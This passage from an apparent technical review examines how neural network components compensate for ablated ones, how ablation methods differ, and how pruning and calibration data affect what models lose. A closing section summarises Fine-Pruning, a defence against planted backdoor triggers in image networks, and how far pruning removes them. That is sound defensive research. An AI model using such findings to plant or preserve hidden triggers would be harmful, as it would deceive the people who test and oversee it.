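The high score depended on removing the Name Movers in particular, rather than on damaging the model in general. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, in how much removing them hurt performance on the task, and in how much it changed the logits. Removing these groups instead gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Normalisation doesn't explain the high score either, since holding the normalisation scales fixed raised it to 0.983.

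The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates the advantage of ablation over studying the intact model. Without any ablation, ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the Name Movers scored 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to the correct name scored 0.96, although this requires already knowing what a Name Mover does. Researchers could therefore have found most of these backups in the intact model by measuring more than each head's separate effect.

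Joint ablation was still necessary to show how much the backups matter:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven components together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive. About half of the original 2.57 remained after removing all eleven, so other components still support the right name.

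### Do the heads at the top of the ranking do the repairing?

A head's effect can grow after an ablation even if its output stays the same, for example because a fixed contribution matters more when there are fewer others. Gong and colleagues therefore also removed the Name Movers while freezing the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. If these heads repair the damage by changing their outputs, freezing them should undo some of the repair.

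Freezing the selected heads' outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backup heads. Freezing random sets of eight heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37 across four samples of prompts. The changes in the selected heads' outputs help to preserve the answer.

However, a large loss does not prove that a method has found the right heads. The eight heads whose activity most closely followed the Name Movers' gave a loss of 1.97, but only three of them were known backups. Gong and colleagues removed each set together with the Name Movers, and compared the resulting logit difference with the one they got by removing the Name Movers and the known backups. The average discrepancy was 0.99 for the heads that conditional co-ablation selected, 1.24 for random heads and 1.79 for the heads with similar activity. This favours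 conditional co-ablation, but its advantage over random heads is modest.

Further tests used other primary sets in GPT-2 small, including induction heads. These sets had no list of known backups to check against, so Gong and colleagues froze one candidate at a time and measured how much repair was lost. The method's scores had a positive rank correlation with this measure in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.123. The scores therefore only weakly predict how much repair an individual head performs.

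They also tested eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each one they removed four induction heads and ten more heads, then measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. Choosing the ten by conditional co-ablation did more damage than choosing them at random in all eight models, 6.7 times as much on average. The average was 6.9 times for a derivative-based score from the intact model, and 4.2 times for ranking heads by their separate effects. Removing heads that were already important may also cause large damage, so these results are weaker evidence of compensation than those in GPT-2 small.

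### What a search for a neuron's backups would need

The method requires the analyst to know which primary components to remove, though not necessarily all of them. Removing just one of the three Name Movers still gave a score of 0.94, but removing all three along with four unrelated heads reduced it to 0.74.

A researcher who finds a neuron with no measurable effect could ablate it and look for components whose effects then grow. This would work if the neuron has one substitute. If it is one of three parallel copies, ablating it leaves two, and removing either one still has no effect. If the neuron is a dormant backup, the researcher would have to guess which components it backs up.

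One search takes a manageable amount of time. Gong and colleagues scored the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on a single graphics processor, using 48 prompts. The model has 448 times as many neurons, so scoring all of them at the same speed would take about 45 hours. Repeating the search with each neuron in turn as the primary set would take more than a thousand years, even if the researcher measured the separate effects only once.

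The method applies to any component that adds to the residual stream. Gong and colleagues ran it on blocks of neighbouring MLP neurons in GPT-2 small to check the implementation, but reported no results on backups among them.

### Joint ablation of individual neurons

There is little direct evidence, even in work from 2025 and 2026, that individual MLP neurons compensate for one another. Wang and colleagues found an early hint of compensation between entire layers. GPT-2 small could still choose the right name after they removed any one MLP layer other than the first, but not after they removed all of those layers together. This doesn't establish that one layer can replace another, because many small losses could also add up to a failure.

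The most detailed neuron-level experiment is the one by Shilov and colleagues on the six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions:

| Neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
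| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest of the six. When only that neuron was left, the divergence was 0.68, compared with 4.56 with all six removed. Yet removing it alone changed almost nothing, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 could largely replace it. With only those two left, the divergence was about 0.2.

Shilov and colleagues had already zeroed nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers, so the results in the table come from a heavily ablated model. In the intact model, more neurons might be able to compensate. Shilov and colleagues also didn't report whether the remaining neurons became more active, which would distinguish self-repair from parallel copies. A third possibility is that the neurons' contributions to the logits add up, and the probabilities hardly change until several neurons are removed. Measuring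 the logits for each subset would help to separate these explanations.

In other groups of neurons, the remaining neurons do not compensate when one is removed. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Removing large random groups of neurons is a poor way to find neurons that replace each other. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 randomly chosen neurons would include both members of a given pair only about five times in a million. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, masking 1,000 random neurons in one part of the MLP calculation changed perplexity only moderately, even though masking four particular neurons was catastrophic.

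A researcher can also remove a direction from a layer's output instead of choosing neurons to ablate. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model whose MLP layers use units built to perform logical operations. Ablating a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction.

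The paper attributes the unit's small effect to redundancy. It found that removing blocks of units did more damage than the sum of their individual effects, which supports this explanation better than the reason it gives, that many units write along the same direction. If a thousand units each supplied a thousandth of the signal, removing one would have a tiny effect even without any compensation.

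*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that a model could still solve 80% of addition prompts when only about 1% of its neurons kept their normal activations and the rest were set to their average values. Because the other 99% were ablated together, they couldn't have compensated for one another, so most of them aren't needed for these correct answers. Some could still be backups for the 1%, which the experiment left intact.

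## Varying the strength and form of the intervention

The ablations described so far removed a component's signal in a single step. A researcher who can compare only the intact and ablated models can't tell whether later components reacted to the damage or had already been responding to that signal.

The four-neuron network shows what intermediate steps can add. Its output is *a* + *b* when the rare feature is absent, and its backup is *b* = ReLU(*x* − *a*). Suppose a second network has the backup ReLU(2(*x* − *a*) − 1) instead. If *x* = 1 and a researcher lowers *a* in steps, the two networks behave like this:

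| Activation of *a* | Original backup | Output | Second backup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing *a* completely has no effect in either network, but removing half of it halves the output in the second. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore counts a component as fully unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same however much of it is ablated. This stricter test detects *a* in the second network but not in the first, where the backup compensates exactly for whatever amount is removed.

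### Turning down one neuron's signal

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a graded experiment on four language models from different families: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the margin, the average logit across spellings of the right answer minus the average across spellings of the wrong answer.

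In each model, one or two "core" MLP neurons accounted for much of the judgement. Replacing their activations with those from the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

Ahmad and colleagues then changed the core's activation in steps. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement of a pair and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, they set it to

3 + 2*λ*,

where 3 is the midpoint and 2 is half the difference. The dose *λ* = 1 gives the intact value of 5. At *λ* = 0 the neuron no longer indicates which statement the model is reading, and at *λ* = −1 it has the value for the false statement.

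At each dose, they measured what a later neuron contributed. They replaced its activation with its value on the other statement, where they had dosed the core by the same amount, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. They found that contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + *γ* × *λ*.

Here "own" is the contribution at the midpoint, and the slope *γ* is the rate at which the contribution changes with the core's signal. A *relay* has a positive slope, so it helps less as the signal fades. A *counterweight* has a negative slope, so it works against the core's signal, but less as the signal fades.

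One counterweight in Mistral has an own value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at the midpoint and almost exactly zero after a full swap. A researcher who compared only the two ends would see 0.8 of apparent compensation, although within this range the neuron never gives the right answer any real support. It merely stops opposing it. (The swap lowered the average margin from 5.8 to 2.5.)

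### How many components follow the line

Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which components to test, looking for output vectors that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Most of the 68 are single MLP neurons (35 counterweights and 14 relays), and the rest are directions within attention heads or MLP layers. These results are some of the most direct evidence that individual neurons can compensate for one another.

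Having a reliable slope doesn't make a response straight, so Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions had an R² of between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. (An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.)

This test is weaker than it looks, because a line fitted in the same way would predict the second backup's half-steps with an R² of 0.89, even though that backup, shown in the table, switches on only after *a* has lost half its signal. Leaving out the midpoint is more informative. A line fitted to the other four doses would miss the second backup's midpoint by 37.5% of its range, but the median miss in the four language models was 9%. Most of the responses therefore seem to be gradual, although a slightly curved line fitted them better than a straight one.

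A component can respond gradually to an intervention even if it is inactive in the intact model. The original backup *b* would also follow a straight line, with a slope of −0.5, but it contributes nothing until someone interferes with *a*. The Mistral neuron, by contrast, already opposes the answer before any intervention. Ahmad and colleagues also found that slopes tended to be steeper when the later component's reading weights lined up with the core's output vector, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports their view that the coupling is built into the trained network, though the alignment does not predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. The alignment also correlates about as strongly with the component's effect in the intact model as with the size of the slope.

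They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's "Mary and John" circuit, weakening two of the Name Movers by swapping the names. Of the ten known circuit heads in later layers, seven had responses that fit a line, and all seven counteracted the change: five Backup Name Movers, the third Name Mover and one Negative Name Mover. The Negative Name Mover's slope was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Much of the response therefore came from this head opposing the Name Movers less, rather than from backups taking over.

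The experiments cover one task in four models and a second task in GPT-2 small. The 52-to-16 split probably reflects the choice of components with readable output words. The fitted lines hold only within the range of activations that each pair of statements produces, and the responses level off beyond a full swap. A reliable slope can also be tiny. One Llama neuron's fitted contribution rose from about −0.001 to 0.003, compared with an intact margin of about 3.9. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule out components that truly switch on only after an ablation.

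All the core neurons also had large effects. The experiments show what can happen downstream of an important neuron, but not how often a neuron has no measurable effect because other neurons compensate.

### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

According to Ahmad and colleagues, the final normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation may account for 30% of the self-repair they measured after ablating attention heads. These figures are compatible because they come from different interventions and measure different things.

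Rushing and Nanda's ablations usually reduced the norm of the residual stream, which normalisation then scaled up. Ahmad and colleagues replaced one activation with another, sometimes a larger one, and this often increased the norm.

The two studies also differ in what the rescaling acts on. Rushing and Nanda measured the correct token's whole logit, and in the earlier example a 2% rescaling added 0.3 to it. Ahmad and colleagues measured single neurons, where the same 2% would change a contribution of −1.42 by only 0.03, in the wrong direction for compensation, and no rescaling could turn it positive. Their 4.5% is also the highest figure for three example neurons, at a dose far beyond a full swap. At a full swap, the highest was 0.6%. They caution that the result does not carry over to ablations that delete a component's output.

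### Where ordinary ablations fall on the scale

Each standard ablation corresponds to a dose that the researcher doesn't choose. For the neuron with activations of 5 and 1, zero ablation is a dose of −1.5, which goes further than a full swap. Mean ablation is a dose of 0 if the average is 3. Resample ablation is a dose of 1 if the replacement comes from a true statement and −1 if it comes from a false one.

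If this neuron's counterweight had a slope of −0.4, mean ablation would produce 0.4 of apparent compensation, while resample ablation would produce either 0 or 0.8, depending on the replacement text. The choice of text could therefore cause some of the noise in measured self-repair.

Mean ablation can also be extreme for individual inputs. If the neuron's activations on another pair are 3.6 and 3.2, the replacement value of 3 is well outside that pair's range, and on the true statement it is a dose of −2. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation went outside the pair's range for 8% of pairs with one Name Mover and 40% with the other.

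The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most associated with each of several grammatical phenomena. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or above in five models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were often far from zero in GPT-2. In the other five models they were close to zero, so the two methods were nearly the same intervention and their agreement is not an independent check.

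Zero and mean ablation can also give similar results for components with large effects. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its performance on maths word problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

Ablation methods can agree on one kind of test and disagree on another. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified the components behind particular predictions. When it removed them, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When it kept only those components and ablated all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling. More predictions survived zero ablation partly because it also removed components that opposed them.

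### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's activation with whichever constant keeps the model's outputs closest to the original on the evaluation set. They find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's average activation.

They argue that replacing a component's output with any constant removes all the information it carried about the input. If one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from the value itself, an effect they call spoofing. Resampling can't do less expected harm than the best constant, because its expected harm is an average of the harm done by many fixed values.

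For the median component on the "Mary and John" sentences, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. By this reasoning, at least 89% of the median component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the replacement value.

Optimal ablation therefore guards against calling a component important because of a bad replacement value, but it doesn't help to explain a null result. Later components can still respond during the search, so the constant it finds may be one for which they compensate well. In the four-neuron network, zero is an optimal constant for *a* on the evaluation set because *b* then compensates fully, so optimal ablation would show no effect for *a*. The constant is also fitted to the evaluation set, so the method can't detect a specialised neuron whose inputs are missing from that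 set.

### Pathways that natural inputs never use

An intervention can also create an effect that never occurs in the intact network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units whose activations on input *x* are (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals *x*. The third unit carries the signal, the first has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but never active.

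Suppose a researcher runs the network on *x* = 1 and copies in the sum of the first two activations from a run on *x* = 5, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the signal itself. But the third unit hasn't changed, and the effect comes entirely from the second unit, which is zero on every natural input.

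Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction, or weighted combination of neurons, in one MLP layer to push the model towards the wrong name when copied between sentences. Copying that direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while copying the whole layer's activations raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

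In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They show that the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal, also fails the test because it keeps only 20% of its effect once the ignored part is removed. They also note that patches in GPT-2's MLP layers changed the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure.

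Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, attribute much of the problem to how researchers find such directions. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation vector add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, and training that rewards a large effect will tend to select such parts. When they trained directions in fourteen models to match the effect of the whole state just before the output, most of the excess disappeared.

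Ablating single neurons doesn't involve training a direction, but forcing a neuron to be active carries a similar risk. The second unit in the toy network is inert, since removing it, alone or together with other units, changes nothing on any input. Yet setting it to 2 raises the output by 4. Injecting activity can therefore make an inert neuron look like a backup or a specialist.

Even adding the average difference between two classes can activate a unit that is silent on natural data. Grant and colleagues construct a network that reads four numbers and assigns class A if its score is positive. One of its hidden units computes ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), which is zero on all the natural examples. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the unit's output to 0.5, which is the only reason the network now assigns class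 A.

Taking a replacement value from a real input doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose natural activations of two neurons lie within a circle of radius 1. If one input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1), taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustively mixing values produces unnatural combinations for nearly any shape of natural region. They suggest checking which units an intervention switches on and moving the altered activations back towards natural ones.

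### Backups that may never act in use

Joint ablation is especially prone to this problem, because each additional replacement can move the network further from any state it reaches naturally. Suppose two neurons, *p* and *q*, have activations between 3 and 4 on every input, and a later unit computes ReLU(3 − *p* − *q*) and subtracts the result from the output. Setting only one of them to zero has no effect, because the other is still at least 3. Setting both to zero activates the later unit and lowers the output by 3.

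Parallel copies produce the same pattern, but here neither neuron has a function that the other could take over. Any values between 3 and 4 would leave the later unit inactive. Removing both neurons by mean or resample ablation also has no effect, so the apparent compensation comes from setting their activations to zero.

Repeating a joint ablation with several natural replacement values would reveal this case. A researcher can also check whether the supposed backup ever acts without an ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2 small's Backup Name Movers sometimes move names on ordinary text, so this behaviour is not just a product of the experiment.

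The backup *b* in the four-neuron network would fail this check. Because *a* equals *x* on every input, *b* never fires and plays no part in how the intact network produces its answers. Anyone who plans to delete *a* still needs to know about *b*, because *b* can fire once *a* is gone.

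## What pruned networks lose

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network that seem unimportant, usually to reduce the computation needed to run it. Engineers measure importance on a small sample of data, called the calibration set, and often use the results to delete half of the network. Pruned networks therefore show, on a much larger scale than single ablations, what happens when people assume that parts with no effect on a sample have no effect at all.

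### Scoring importance on a calibration set

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Wanda, which scores individual weights, the numbers by which a neuron multiplies its inputs. The score is

|*w*| × ‖*x*‖,

where *w* is the weight and ‖*x*‖ is the norm of the input it multiplies: the square root of the sum of that input's squares over every token in the calibration set. The calibration set was 128 passages from the web collection C4.

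Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. If a neuron multiplies an input of norm 50 by 0.2 and an input of norm 1 by 2, the scores are 10 and 2, so Wanda deletes the second weight even though it is larger. When Sun and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of each neuron's weights, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% in LLaMA-7B, but only from 67.0% to 66.7% in the much larger LLaMA-65B.

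Wanda gives a score of zero to any weight whose input is zero throughout the calibration set, however large the weight is, because the input's norm is zero. If a specialised neuron stays silent because its triggers are missing from the calibration text, Wanda will delete its outgoing weights first. The outgoing weights of a dormant backup neuron also score zero. However, Wanda prunes one layer at a time and recomputes the activations before scoring the next, so if earlier cuts activate a backup in a later layer, its score rises in time to save it. The specialised neuron's score stays at zero because its triggers are still missing.

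Parallel copies can all score highly, because the score measures what a weight contributes, not whether something else could replace it. A low score therefore shows that the weight contributed little on the calibration set, which an ablation with no effect does not show.

### Image classifiers that forget selectively

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early evidence that accuracy does not show what pruning removes. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common predicted class differed between the 30 pruned networks and 30 unpruned ones.

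| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant shift | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| None, weights stored at half precision | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |

At 70% pruning, overall accuracy had fallen by less than 2 percentage points, but 372 of the 1,000 classes had shifted significantly. Some gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. At the 5% significance level used, about 50 classes would show a significant shift by chance. The 372 classes are far more than chance would produce, but the 68 that shifted at 30% pruning are only weak evidence.

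The images that pruned and unpruned networks classified differently were unusually hard. Unpruned networks correctly classified only 39.8% of the images whose answers changed at 90% pruning. In a study with 85 volunteers, 59% of the images with changed answers showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images, and 44% required a distinction between very similar classes, compared with 9% of other images. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images.

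These images may not all depend on specialised weights. If a network gives "paddle" and "canoe" nearly equal scores, almost any change to its weights can switch its answer. Storing the weights at half precision changed 2,019 answers, more than 30% pruning did. The excess over that number at 90% pruning is better evidence that the deleted weights had been helping with unusual images.

ImageNet's classes are of similar size, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare ones. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) studied rarity more directly, using photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes. It found that attributes rare in the training set were overrepresented in the images most affected by pruning.

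Pruned networks also did worse on kinds of image missing from the ordinary test set. Hooker and colleagues artificially corrupted the photographs. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.1% on brightened images, but from 42.2% to 25.3% on images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white.

### Changing the calibration text

Hooker and colleagues pruned the networks above during training, so the surviving weights could adapt. Most methods for large language models prune after training, so researchers can vary the calibration text alone and compare what is lost. Williams and Aletras (2023) made the first extensive comparison in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* and found that performance on individual tasks varied substantially with the calibration text.

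Later studies disagree about how much the choice of calibration set matters, partly because they test different abilities. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) compared calibration sets on nine tasks and found C4 dependable but not the best. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that the choice had little effect on how well pruned models judged whether two sentences mean the same, but a large effect on how well they classified the sentiment of reviews.

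Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, argue that the apparent robustness comes from averaging. They deleted 60% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, a method that also adjusts the surviving weights so that each layer's output on the calibration set stays close to the original. Each calibration set had 128 passages. The table gives the pruned model's score as a percentage of the intact model's:

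| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Maths problems (MetaMath) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Equal mixture of four types | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

The choice of text hardly affects the pruned model's results on common-sense tests, but it determines whether the model works at all on code. Testing only common sense would therefore make the choice seem unimportant.

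The loss on code with C4 calibration isn't enough to show specialisation. Code may be fragile, since one wrong token can break a program, so general damage would show up there first. But pruning with the mixture removes just as many weights and preserves general ability almost as well as pruning with C4, and it keeps about half of the model's coding ability, so fragility can't explain the difference.

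Part of the difference probably comes from SparseGPT's adjustments to the surviving weights, though. Wanda leaves those weights alone, so calibration affects only which weights it deletes. Switching from C4 to the mixture raised Wanda's retained coding score from 1.3% to 14.7%, a much smaller improvement than SparseGPT's. The choice of text therefore protects weights that code needs even without adjustments. Xu and colleagues note that the gap between the methods is consistent with SparseGPT's adjustments adding to this effect but does not prove it.

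The choice of calibration text matters less when pruning removes fewer weights. Averaged over the four abilities, calibrating with C4 preserved 93% of the original performance at 30% pruning, and calibrating with the mixture preserved 98%. At 60% pruning, they preserved 40% and 59%.

*Think Before You Prune* (2025) describes reasoning models as more sensitive to pruning than other language models, and argues that importance scores should come from the reasoning the model itself generates. In *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), the choice of calibration data strongly affected results with SliceGPT, which shrinks the vectors passed between layers, but affected results with ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, much less.

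### Calibrating in one language and testing in another

Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, deleted half the weights of several models, calibrating the pruning in each of seven languages. Calibrating in the target language almost always gave the lowest perplexity. For Llama-3-8B pruned with SparseGPT, perplexity on Arabic was 17.2 with Arabic calibration and 34.4 with English calibration.

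Results were less consistent on tasks such as answering questions. Calibrating in the target language worked best in 26 of 50 comparisons, still more than the roughly seven expected by chance. Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibrating in a language protects features specific to it, but that knowledge and reasoning depend on features shared across languages, which pruning damages regardless of the calibration language.

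Kurz and colleagues also examined individual MLP neurons. The neurons most specific to one language fired least often but tended to have large outputs, and pruning disturbed their firing patterns more than those of other neurons. This is consistent with specialisation, but they deleted weights throughout the model, so they did not isolate the effect of losing those neurons.

### Removing whole experts

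In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Removing an expert ablates many neurons at once, all of which the router already switches on and off together.

If an engineer deletes an expert, the router sends its tokens to the next-best one. This is a built-in form of compensation, though the substitute may process those tokens badly.

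The simplest way to prune experts is to delete those the router uses least. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) deleted the less-used half of the experts in Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model for writing software, and its average coding score fell from 0.636 to 0.010. When they used their own method, REAP, to choose which half to delete, the score was 0.619.

REAP scores an expert by averaging

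router weight × ‖expert's output‖

over only the tokens that the router sends to it. Suppose one expert handles 1% of tokens with an average product of 5, and another handles half of them with an average of 0.2. Averaged over all tokens, they would score 0.05 and 0.1, and the rare specialist would go first. REAP scores them 5 and 0.2. But it can protect only specialists that appear in the calibration set, because an expert that receives no tokens scores zero. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4 instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, in several models to 0%.

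In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) used REAP to test for the same problem between languages. They pruned four models by 25% or 50%, calibrating on English, Lithuanian or mixed-language text from either Wikipedia or the European Parliament. They tested the resulting 48 pruned models on the same 900 reading questions in both languages.

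At 25% pruning with English calibration, the median accuracy loss was 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, a model kept 93.3% accuracy in English while its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, no better than guessing. Switching to Lithuanian calibration raised Lithuanian accuracy by an average of 25.5 points across both pruning levels and never significantly lowered English accuracy. The improvement was even larger for the parliamentary text, which had the same content in both languages, so differences in subject matter can't explain it.

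At 25% pruning, 90% to 94% of the experts kept under one calibration language were also kept under the other, so a small number of experts accounted for most of the difference in results. The experts removed under English calibration had received 20.2% of the router's selections on Lithuanian text and 13.6% on English text. In the last layers, the eight most used experts received 55% to 72% of the selections for Lithuanian, compared with 19% to 39% for English.

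These results point to both explanations. English lost 13.6% of its routing but almost no accuracy, so other experts probably compensated. Lithuanian lost somewhat more routing and far more accuracy, which suggests that it depended on experts with no good substitute. But the evidence is a correlation, and among the English-calibrated models, the extra routing that Lithuanian lost did not predict how much more accuracy it lost than English did.

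Other studies found that English calibration works well. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and tested it in seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian. English calibration remained competitive under moderate pruning and fell behind only when they removed more experts. They could remove about half the experts before performance dropped below the original model's. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) found that widely used languages needed no calibration text of their own.

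The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the languages in these two studies are common in training data, while Lithuanian makes up only 0.17% of a recent web archive. The studies also used different scoring methods, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Some of Salim and colleagues' pruned models outscored the intact one on tests of maths and general knowledge, so those tests may be poor at detecting what pruning removes.

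More calibration text of the same kind doesn't help much. Salim and colleagues saw no consistent gain beyond a small sample. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) found that five worked examples were enough to identify over 90% of the experts that DeepSeek-R1 needed for a subject, and 25 were enough to identify 99%.

### Neurons that respond to a planted trigger

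In all these studies, researchers have to infer what the deleted parts did. Networks with a planted trigger are an exception. They are trained to behave normally on ordinary inputs but give wrong answers when a particular pattern is present, so a defender who knows the pattern can test for the hidden behaviour directly.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied how to defend three backdoored networks, which recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. A particular pair of sunglasses triggered the face network's backdoor every time. The network was still 97.8% accurate on clean images, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

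Their defence runs the network on clean inputs, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer (feature maps, as in the image networks described earlier) by average activation, and removes the least active first. It stops when clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount. Pruning went through roughly three phases. Removing the first neurons changed nothing, with or without the trigger. Removing the next group weakened the trigger's effect but did not change clean accuracy. After that, clean accuracy began to fall.

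The neurons in the middle group are clearly specialised. They are quiet on clean data, where removing them has no effect, but the trigger depends on them. The first group is harder to interpret. The trigger's success rate fell sharply only after between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, and many of those removed early responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. They could be inert, or they could respond to another kind of input that nobody tested.

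When Liu and colleagues pruned neurons until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%, the trigger's success rate fell from 99% to 0% in the face network, from 77% to 13% in the speech network and from 98% to 35% in the traffic-sign network. Neurons that are inactive on clean inputs are therefore not always separable from those the network uses for its normal task, and removing the inactive ones does not guarantee that the planted behaviour has gone.

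### Reading the losses

If pruning harms performance only on certain inputs, that suggests the removed components were specialised for those inputs, unless performance on them is more easily harmed by pruning in general. Changing the calibration set while deleting the same number of components is a good way to check this, as the results for code and Lithuanian show.

If other neurons compensate instead, early removals should do little harm because substitutes remain, and later removals should do much more. Many pruning curves have this shape. In the Lithuanian study, average losses were 2.4 to 6.9 times larger at 50% pruning than at 25%.

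But a curve can steepen without compensation, because pruning removes the least important components first. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons whose individual effects on the loss are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and these effects add up. Removing the lowest 25 raises the loss by 3.25, and removing the lowest 50 raises it by 12.75, which is 3.9 times as much. That ratio is well within the range for the Lithuanian study, though no neuron in the example compensates for another.

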